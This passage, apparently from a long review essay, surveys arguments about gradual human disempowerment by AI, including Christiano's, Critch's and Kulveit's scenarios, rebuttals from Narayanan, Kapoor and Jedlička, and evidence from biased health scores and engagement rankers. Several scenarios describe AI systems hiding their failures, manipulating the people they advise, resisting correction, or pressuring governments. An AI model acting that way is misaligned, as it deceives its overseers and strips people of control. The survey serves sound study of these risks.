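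Intervening on an agent is partly a technical problem because the agent may resist. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their method fails if the system prevents people from adjusting its objective, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* treats acceptance of shutdown as an alignment problem in its own right. A feed ranker or a health score won't resist, so it is much easier to correct than the planning agents Carlsmith fears.

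Willingness to intervene depends on who controls the system. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person who sets the objective also suffers when it is wrong. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* points out that an AI system may serve its user, its designer or a company's shareholders while affecting many other people. A ranker that maximises revenue may look badly misspecified to its users but well specified to its owners, who would then see no mistake to correct.

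The owner of Wiener's bottle factory at least bears the loss himself, so he will stop production as soon as he learns about it. If someone else had to pay for the unsold bottles, he might keep the factory running.

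## The view that competition and delegation could disempower people without any AI seeking power

Some researchers think competition could lead people to hand over their economies and governments to AI, through decisions that each seem sensible, until people have little influence left. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power. Competition has a similar effect on the owner of a bottle factory, who might keep producing when he wants to stop because his rivals would otherwise take his customers. Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, Jan Kulveit and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have each developed a version of this view, but they disagree about what drives the process and how it ends.

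### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described two failures that he found more realistic than a catastrophe that begins with a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise. One involves systems that seek influence, much like the planners Carlsmith fears. The other, "You get what you measure", needs only a widening gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

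Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick trial can show whether the help was good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. AI widens this gap in difficulty because it can search through many more strategies than people can.

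For a while people notice the problems and improve the proxies. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people leave them to AI as well and judge the results by some other easy measure. For example, police software keeps complaints down by hiding its failures. Investors own increasingly profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Because people do get richer for some time, well-informed people can disagree about whether anything is wrong, and everyone may never come to agree that something is.

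Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a single optimiser and a person who can correct it. Christiano adds competition between organisations. Those with measurable goals tend to be more successful, so they control a growing share of resources, and people who can see what everyone is neglecting have less and less power to protect it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo challenged this in a discussion with Christiano under Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. He pointed out that machines became stronger than people long ago, but people still decided how to use them. Christiano replied that physical power serves one long-term goal about as well as another, whereas automated reasoning may be much easier to apply to some goals than to others.

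Ngo also pointed out that developers have better measures than the ones they train on. Training needs feedback that is easy enough to collect in huge quantities, but people can judge a system already in use by its results over a year. A system that had never trained on those results would not have learned to game them. Christiano expected developers to start using yearly results to choose which systems to keep, which might leave them with systems that do well for a year but badly over a century. Ngo thought selection that slow would have little effect. They disagreed partly about how trained systems behave over periods longer than their training covered, which Christiano regarded as an open empirical question.

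### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch focused less on what any one system is aiming at than on processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives.

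Critch's main story starts with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and a new kind of factory that can build almost anything. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including improving the management software itself. Within a few years most of these companies have no human workers left, though they have given their former workers very generous retirement packages. Critch calls the resulting network the "production web".

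Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, and people get plenty of cheap goods. But the companies settle their deals in digital currencies, so regulators cannot trace the payments. Lawyers can't build a case because cases under competition law depend on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the web of companies is serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot stop it. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

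Critch then changes the details. In one variation, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up with the web, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries must follow or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more still pushes companies toward it. Shutting down or correcting one company would not remove that pressure, and a rival would take over its business.

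He makes two proposals, which he considers complementary. Developers could give every system a strong preference against marginalising people, and governments could reduce the competitive pressure and reward cooperation. He also says that some of these processes are good. For example, companies might compete to provide better ways of regulating AI.

The early steps of the story are easier to believe than the last ones. A company that reliably served its shareholders would not use up the air those shareholders breathe, so the story also depends on companies' real objectives having drifted from anything their owners want. Critch assumes this when he describes those objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that training shaped to suit business. In his fastest version, automated organisations give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation, and send armed drones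 to pressure heads of state. Carlsmith would surely call that seeking power, even though no single system is in charge.

### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It had reached mainstream news by October 2026, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) reported that one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The argument has six claims:

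1. Economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, for example by voting, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
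5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human preferences, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to survive.

The first claim does not mean that existing systems are just. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property and revoked rights, and that ideologies have driven people to genocide. But even the worst of these systems depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. People easily overlook this implicit control because they have never seen a society without it.

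| System | Explicit control | Implicit control |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People choose what to buy and where to work | Companies need workers and customers |
| Culture | People choose what to read, watch and pass on | Ideas need human minds to spread, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out |
| State | People vote and protest | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers |

In the United States, workers' pay amounts to about 60% of GDP and consumer spending to about 70%. Wages fund much of that spending, so automation that reduced the share of GDP going to workers' pay would probably reduce the share going to consumer spending too. Companies would then have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Similarly, a government that got most of its money from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

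Even people who foresee this disempowerment have strong incentives to adopt AI. Companies that refuse will lose business to those that adopt it. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system almost immediately. Regulation tends to lag behind. Students who expect machines to take over a profession may also stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and makes the prediction come true.

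The first users are likely to feel more powerful. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives examples in which a financial firm's trading system beats human traders, and politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses because the AI's strategy was better. The board still has its legal authority, but overruling the AI has become very expensive.

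Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered may still be rich but have a much smaller share of economic power, while those who are absolutely disempowered struggle to get what they need to live. An example with invented numbers shows how one could lead to the other. Suppose wages start at 60 and grow by 2% a year, while all other income starts at 40 and grows by 10%. After 30 years, wages have risen to about 109, but their share of total income has fallen from 60% to about 13%. If the price of farmland has risen eightfold, as total income has, workers' wages buy less than a quarter of the land they once did. Workers can therefore afford more manufactured goods but less of anything that machines also need and nobody can make more of.

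The example leaves out income from shares and land, which would also rise. People who owned enough of the automated economy could stay wealthy without working. But they would need courts that still enforced their claims and advisers who told them the truth, and the investors Christiano describes do not have such advisers.

Governments could try to protect people by taxing automation or reserving some jobs for humans. According to the fifth claim, this might fail because companies that have grown rich by automating can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Favourable laws then make them richer, and states could use AI to influence culture in ways that make it harder for people to organise. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture goes wrong first, because it gives people the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence that this has started, it says that recommendation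 algorithms have shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the only source it cites for such large effects dates from 2014.

The third claim is the most important and the most open to doubt. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and have considerable influence. So explicit control can outlast a group's economic usefulness, at least in a society where other people still work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' rights depend on institutions staffed by human officials, judges and police, who expect to retire themselves. Nobody has seen what happens to such rights when hardly anyone's work is needed, so historical evidence can't settle the question.

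### Small disruptions and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) expects a different ending. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger that might itself be modest causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems trivial but the total can cause irreversible damage.

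Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience and collapses if a shock exceeds what remains. AI-related disruptions remove 8 units a year, and repairs restore 5. After 20 years the society has 40 units and could survive a shock of 30. Four years later it has 28, and the same shock would destroy it. If repairs restored 8 units a year, the society could always survive that shock. The numbers are invented, but in any model like this the danger depends on whether damage outpaces repair, so examining the final shock may reveal little about why the society collapsed.

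Kasirzadeh describes how small failures could spread through economic, political and military systems. A minor trading error can set off a chain of automated responses across a market. A government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with still more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. In her main scenario, set in 2040, fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and attackers use networks of hacked household devices against power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

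Many of the people in this scenario mean harm, such as criminals who hack the devices and terrorists who use AI to design pathogens. Her hypothesis is therefore broader than the claim that competition and delegation alone could disempower people. The AI also doesn't need to be as capable, because society can become fragile long before machines can replace most workers.

### Slow loss and sudden collapse

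Despite these differences, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts as examples of the same gradual view. But their warning signs would differ. Failures such as blackouts, market crashes and attacks would precede a collapse like the one Kasirzadeh describes, with recovery taking longer each time. The gradual disempowerment Kulveit describes could happen while output rose and services improved. The main sign would be that people's decisions made less difference to the results.

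A collapse might also destroy the data centres and power stations that AI needs, in which case survivors would no longer be competing with it. In a prosperous society that no longer needed people, the machines would still be running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that delegation alone is not enough to show that the result is permanent.

Gradual disempowerment could still happen quickly. The researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's essay had left readers thinking machines would never take control by force. Christiano agreed that there had been a misunderstanding. In his first scenario, he expected a robot takeover perhaps within about a year of things going wrong, because technology would be advancing so quickly by then. He had written about the earlier period because it was people's last chance to change the outcome. He later told Ngo that the gradual decline might well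 end abruptly, unless people were too disorganised to put up a fight.

### Which steps need agents

These accounts do not show that feed rankers and credit scorers could disempower humanity, because a system can be an agent without seeking power. An AI worker that runs a warehouse and accepts being switched off makes plans, but it isn't trying to take control of anything. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that disempowerment does not require agentic action by AI, which is plausible if it means that no AI has to plan a takeover. But their third claim assumes AI that can do most of the work people do, and much of that work involves carrying out long tasks and adapting when something goes wrong.

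| Step | Could non-agentic optimisers be enough? |
|---|---|
| A measurable goal crowds out others | Yes, if companies keep choosing whichever version scores best |
| Competitors have to adopt the same software | Yes |
| Overruling the software becomes expensive | Yes, where its scores or forecasts beat human judgement |
| Small disruptions make society fragile | Largely, though some of the examples involve agents or criminals |
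| Economies and states stop needing human workers | Probably not |
| Companies trade, build and expand without people | No |

Hiring is a small example of the competitive step. The *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup* quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that young people use ChatGPT to write job applications, employers use AI to read them, and nobody gets hired. An applicant who stops using AI just sends fewer applications, and an employer who stops has to read thousands of them. Both sides might prefer the old arrangement, but neither can restore it alone, even though the programs involved only write and sort applications.

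Critch's example of a "flash war" shows how a non-agentic system could contribute directly to a disaster. Two hostile countries use AI to detect attacks. In one version, the system automatically launches a devastating retaliation. In the other, a person must approve the retaliation but has public instructions to do so whenever the system reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. The detector only has to classify signals, because the countries have already supplied the weapons and the policy of retaliating.

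Christiano told Ngo that his scenario involved systems with a detailed understanding of the world, not narrow ones, and that if "agentic" covers everything that can steer the future, then he was talking about agents. In his view, Facebook's news feed steers the world toward political polarisation only in the sense that a toaster steers it toward more toast, because improving the feed's predictions would not make it any better at polarising people. He thought A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions and keeps the more successful one, came much closer to steering the future. If a company tested for effects on more people over longer periods, the process would steer events toward whatever the company was measuring.

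If the only AI systems were non-agentic optimisers, people's explicit control could weaken a great deal. They might vote based on distorted information, and officials might be afraid to overrule a forecast. But people would keep most of their implicit control, because employers would still need staff, governments would still need taxpayers and soldiers, and people could strike or refuse orders. A flash war could end that control by killing everyone at once. Otherwise, losing it seems to require either agents or a collection of services, like Drexler's, that can together do nearly all human work.

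*Who's in Charge?* (2026), whose authors include Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud from the 2025 paper, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Someone who lets an assistant make more of the decisions may outperform a colleague who makes them all. Both are still employed, but the one who delegates more has less say over the work.

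The same research looked for early signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study, gives the example of someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative. An assistant might confirm the suspicion without question, tell the user what to value, or write an angry message that the user sends unchanged and later regrets. *Who's in Charge?* describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural, because it reduces what people can do and not only how well they choose. A person could get excellent advice from an AI and still have no way to influence a company that no longer needed workers.

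Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, also expects the trouble to come from how people reorganise their work. He thinks current agents are too unreliable to take over, and that companies will make them reliable largely by rebuilding human jobs around what AI can do. Waymo took a similar approach, first introducing its driverless cars in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was sunny. A workplace redesigned this way may be more efficient, but its owners could find it hard to bring people back.

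### Whether honest advisers would prevent it

Advanced AI might warn people that they were losing control. Shulman made a strong version of this argument in reply to Christiano. He said that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. If they had already lost the ability to reverse such harms, they would soon lose nearly everything. He therefore expected people either to correct these problems quickly or to lose almost all control quickly, rather than decline slowly.

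This is a serious problem for Christiano's scenario, which depends on people failing to build AI that really tries to help them. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano said that people would probably solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and his essay describes what might happen if they don't. In that case, the advisers would have the same flaw. Training them on users' ratings could make them good at seeming helpful, and a reassuring answer may earn a better rating than an alarming one.

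The objection is weaker against Critch and Kulveit, because in their accounts people can understand the danger and still be unable to stop. Suppose ten companies are deciding whether to automate. Each gains 5 by automating but also causes a loss of 1 to every company, including itself. An honest adviser would tell each company that automating leaves it 4 better off, whatever the others do. The adviser would also warn that if all ten automate, each will lose 5 overall (5 − 10 = −5). A company that chose not to automate because of this warning would still suffer the losses its rivals caused, without getting any of the gains.

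Besides giving warnings, good advisers could draft an agreement that none of the ten would automate, check that everyone was keeping to it, and work out a fine large enough to make cheating unprofitable, which in this example is anything above 4. Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar when they call for AI delegates that represent people's interests while remaining competitive. But they also say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

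Such an agreement would be much easier to reach early, while the companies still needed workers and governments still needed voters. Later, the companies that had gained most from automation would have the most money to spend on opposing the fine. They would also have excellent advisers, who could be perfectly aligned with them.

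## The view that societies notice harmful systems and correct them

Unlike the ten companies in that example, which answer to nobody, real companies face unions, courts, regulators and voters. Some researchers expect these groups to notice when AI does harm and to restrain it. They think accounts of disempowerment leave out most of what happens between a system's invention and its effects on society.

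### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly, but over decades. They call AI "normal" to mean that people can manage it the way they have managed other powerful technologies, not that it is harmless or predictable.

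Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is how much it can change its surroundings. Power depends largely on what people allow. A model that could choose the right drug every time would have no power over patients until a hospital let it prescribe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

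*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for the World Bank, describes four stages from invention to impact, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The slides use the example of programming, where language models came first, then AI code editors, then people making simple apps for themselves. The last stage can be extremely slow. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

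People who hold this view expect the most caution where mistakes are most serious. Tools that predict crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment mostly still use simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because nobody can test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices also give doctors reasons to be cautious. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

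People would keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access it needs for its job. Software that schedules nurses, for instance, has no need to change prescriptions. Narayanan and Kapoor think such measures require no scientific breakthrough and can work even if nobody solves the alignment problem.

Much of this is persuasive for systems that only score or rank. An outside audit exposed the bias in the American health score, which had no means of concealing it. But least privilege, which limits a system to the access its task requires, would not have helped, because the harm came through the one decision that hospitals wanted the score to inform.

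The evidence of slow adoption is also less reassuring about these systems than about advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that simple prediction tools are widely used in decisions with serious consequences. Institutions that were too cautious to adopt complex methods still adopted simple ones, and hospitals were already using Epic's tool when outsiders found that it worked badly. An institution that takes decades to adopt a technology may take decades to get rid of it, as air traffic control shows.

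People noticed a possible problem with the British liver score, but correction lagged. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, lists one from November 2024 about whether the score systematically excludes younger patients. In 2025, patient groups were still asking for independent experts to review the score.

### How fast people adopted AI by 2026

When Narayanan and Kapoor first made their case, they could point to a large gap between trying AI and relying on it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, quotes their figures for August 2024, when about 40% of American adults had used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A year later the gap was still wide by some measures. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day.

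Software engineering has since adopted AI much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, call adoption "exceptionally rapid" and say that working with supervised coding agents has become the norm. They argue that even there, people still decide what to build and answer for the result, while AI takes over most of the work in between.

Their main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI agents increased the number of lines written by a factor of eight but the number of software releases by only 30%, because people still limited the pace of releases. Yet developers also produced about six times as many lines for each release (8 ÷ 1.3), so anyone who checks the code has far more to check. In a smaller study of volunteers, code that people accepted from an unsupervised agent introduced security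 flaws at nine times the rate of code written by humans alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that badly supervised agents are rare and that stories about them spread because they are shocking. They admit that nobody has good data on whether careless use in high-stakes work is increasing. This is a significant gap, because societies can only correct harmful systems if people notice them.

People who use a system every day may not know how it affects their work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the trial is better evidence of this kind of misjudgment than of how useful AI is now.

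The same review describes a more basic objection to the slow-adoption argument, which is that sufficiently capable AI might remove the obstacles to its own use by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job as a new employee does. Past technologies could not do this. Electricity, for example, could not redesign a factory to make better use of electric motors. If the objection is right, today's figures are a poor guide to what happens once such systems exist.

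The premise that adoption is slow looks weaker than it did in 2025, at least where there are few regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor now put more weight on choice, arguing that norms, laws and liability can keep people accountable even after the technical obstacles have gone. That may well be true, but slow adoption would have protected people without anyone having to act, whereas politicians have to pass laws and officials have to enforce them.

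They had already limited the argument from slowness in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They wrote that slow adoption protects jobs but doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker can use a new model without first reorganising a company. They recommend countering misuse with resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals and power grid operators could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. They prefer this to restricting which models companies may release, since rivals can match the best models within months. But resilience requires many agencies to work together, and they acknowledge that the American government is not good at that.

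### Jedlička's case against a smooth decline

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raises a similar doubt from sociology. He objects that Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts of gradual disempowerment include only positive feedback, which pushes a change further in the same direction. He finds no negative feedback, which pushes back against a change, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm, so society in both accounts slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

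The earlier example of a society that starts with 100 units of resilience, loses 8 a year and repairs only 5 shows how much this matters. Now suppose that people respond to the damage, and that every 10 units of lost resilience lead them to add 1 unit of repair a year. Resilience then falls only until repairs match the damage:

8 = 5 + (100 − R) ÷ 10, so R = 70

With resilience at 70, the society can easily survive the shock of 30 that would have destroyed it before. If it has to lose 25 units of resilience to produce each extra unit of repair, resilience eventually settles at 25, and the same shock destroys it. Negative feedback therefore can't keep the society safe unless it is strong enough.

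Jedlička's charge is somewhat overstated. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider taxes on automation and explain why companies might defeat them. Both include opposition but expect it to fail. Jedlička disagrees with them mainly about how strong it would be, and gives several reasons why it might be stronger than they think.

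People respond to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. Jedlička suggests that when a company cuts jobs, whether the public blames AI may matter more than whether AI was the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on layoffs fits this. In a survey of American hiring managers, 59% admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than money trouble. New York asks companies to report whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, and in the first year none of the more than 160 companies that filed notices said it had. Companies that exaggerate what AI can do may provoke opposition before AI has replaced many workers.

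Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", after the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI starts to advance beyond human control. A social singularity happens when the expectation of such AI disrupts politics enough to redirect its development. Predicting a catastrophe could then prevent it. This mechanism works best for dramatic dangers, though, because few people will organise against a scoring formula they have never heard of.

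Beliefs become more powerful when people organise around them. Jedlička cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He concedes that the direct effect of these revolts was often short-lived, but points out that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

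AI would have organised defenders too. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI companies, their staff and suppliers, and others whose incomes depend on the industry. People attached to AI companions might join them, while others might turn against AI because it seems to limit their freedom. A society could split over AI, and the side that wants to correct a harmful system might lose.

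Differences between countries also make a single worldwide decline less likely. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both its companies and public debate. Jedlička thinks the EU's tradition of protecting workers may help it cope with job losses. A country that kept human officials could show others that doing so was still possible. But this protection might fail if, as in Critch's production web, countries with strict rules lose business to those with lax ones.

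Jedlička also lists path dependence and lock-in among the mechanisms, and these can work against correction. Early decisions limit later ones, even when the early decisions had little to do with which option was best. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over the distance between the rails, and the choice had large technical and financial consequences. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI systems, such as what data to train them on and who may modify them, to affect later systems in a similar way. Public pressure could even entrench a mistake if it led to a hasty law that made everyone adopt the same flawed standard.

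His argument shows more convincingly that the future is hard to predict than that it will be safe. He accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power for decades or permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape one set by machines more intelligent than they are.

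### What the literature on existential risk leaves out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a related gap in academic work when they reviewed 81 papers on AI and existential risk, selected from two large databases. Almost none discussed the economic, political or material conditions that a dangerous AI would need, such as who owns the data centres or how governments regulate them. Most treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow.

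Bareis and colleagues want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is already embedded in society. Some of the exceptions they found do this. One paper proposes starting from the rights people want to protect, so that the same rules could cover both a recommendation system and a far more advanced AI. Another compares uncontrollable AI to the corporate market, which pursues a return on capital and already influences individuals very effectively. This comparison resembles the earlier suggestion that a company and its feed ranker together form a larger optimiser.

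The criticism applies less to the gradual accounts by Christiano, Critch and Kulveit, which all discuss companies, markets and governments at length. Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed work in the two databases, so they would have missed these accounts. Christiano and Critch had published theirs online, and Kulveit's paper did not appear until 2025.

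Bareis and colleagues also go further than their evidence allows when they call the futures in these papers "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories. A paper that ignores institutions has an incomplete argument, but its conclusion could still be true. Studying how AI is embedded in society might even make people more worried. Bareis and colleagues themselves list society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure among the present problems that deserve more attention.

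### A strike that worked

Political attention can produce quick results that don't last. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as a clear sign that society would take the problem seriously. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which Jedlička mentions as an example of resistance, had more concrete results. Film and television writers stopped work in May, partly over pay and partly because they feared that studios would use AI to replace them or cut their fees. The strike lasted 148 days and ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when the studios agreed not to count AI-generated text as source material or require writers to use AI.

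But the strike worked because studios needed writers. Studios that could make films without them would have had little reason to settle. Kulveit and colleagues' strongest reply to the view that societies will correct harmful systems is that correction depends on workers, voters and officials, who lose much of their leverage if AI can do their work. According to Jedlička's summary, Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help security forces contain any revolt.

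Workers can lose leverage even when there are few layoffs, because people a company never hires cannot strike against it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists in which the number of American software engineers kept growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Still, a growing profession has bargaining power, and its members could use it now to secure rules that would remain if they later lost that power.

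This reply is much weaker for systems that only score or rank, because these systems replace few of the people who could object to them. Doctors and nurses could have refused to follow the American health score, but they lacked a reason to because the harm was hard for them or their patients to see.

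## What deployed ranking, scoring and trading systems have done

Researchers compared the records of nearly 50,000 people and found that a medical score was unfair to thousands of patients, which a doctor who sees one patient at a time could hardly notice. Other teams have used experiments and market data to measure the effects of feed rankers, pricing programs and trading programs. None of these systems makes plans about the wider world, so their record is the best available evidence of how much harm an optimiser can do without being an agent.

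### A health score that predicted the wrong thing accurately

Companies rarely let outsiders examine the algorithms they sell, so researchers usually have to guess how they work. But for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the American health score's inputs, predictions and objective, along with records of the patients' later health.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score used one year of insurance claims to predict each patient's costs in the next, and its developers had deliberately left race out of the data. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

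At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Their costs were much closer. In the highest-scoring 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so anyone who tested the score against cost, its own target, would have found little wrong with it. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses.

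The researchers then trained new scores on the same hospital's data. Predicting flare-ups of chronic illness instead of total costs raised the Black share of patients in the top 3% from 14.1% to 26.7%. The illness score was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the score that predicted costs.

The better-known and much higher figure of 46.5% comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used illnesses from the year the score was meant to predict, which could not all have been known in advance.

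Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but this safeguard corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses would have produced 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured who was likely to get a place, but not how many people became sicker because they missed out. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

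### Posts that people read but don't want

Researchers could compare the score with the illnesses it was supposed to measure because hospitals record them. Nobody records whether a social media post was worth reading, so Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked readers directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes. The ranking did not consider whether users wanted to see the posts. Over two weeks in February 2023, researchers collected the first ten posts that the ranker chose for each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all of these posts in random order.

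The posts the ranker selected were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings usually vary). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average ranked post was more hostile than about 59% of the chronological ones. Among political posts, the largest difference was in how much anger the writers expressed, at 0.75 standard deviations. Users also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the posts the ranker selected.

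Overall, users liked the ranked posts very slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their feed. Engagement therefore looks like a tolerable proxy for what people want from most posts, but a poor one for political posts.

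Asking people what they want does not completely solve this. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's posts by the user's stated wishes, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A company that ranked posts this way might please its users while showing them less of what their opponents think. The researchers had more success when they broke ties between equally popular posts by ranking the less hostile one higher, though they had only about 20 posts per user to work with.

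The study captured feeds at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the bad feelings lasted. It may also understate the ranker's influence. If writers have learned to produce the angry posts that the ranker promotes, the chronological feed will contain more of them too, and comparing the two feeds will miss that part of the effect.

### What hostile posts do to readers

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether seeing hostile posts affects people. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without X's help.

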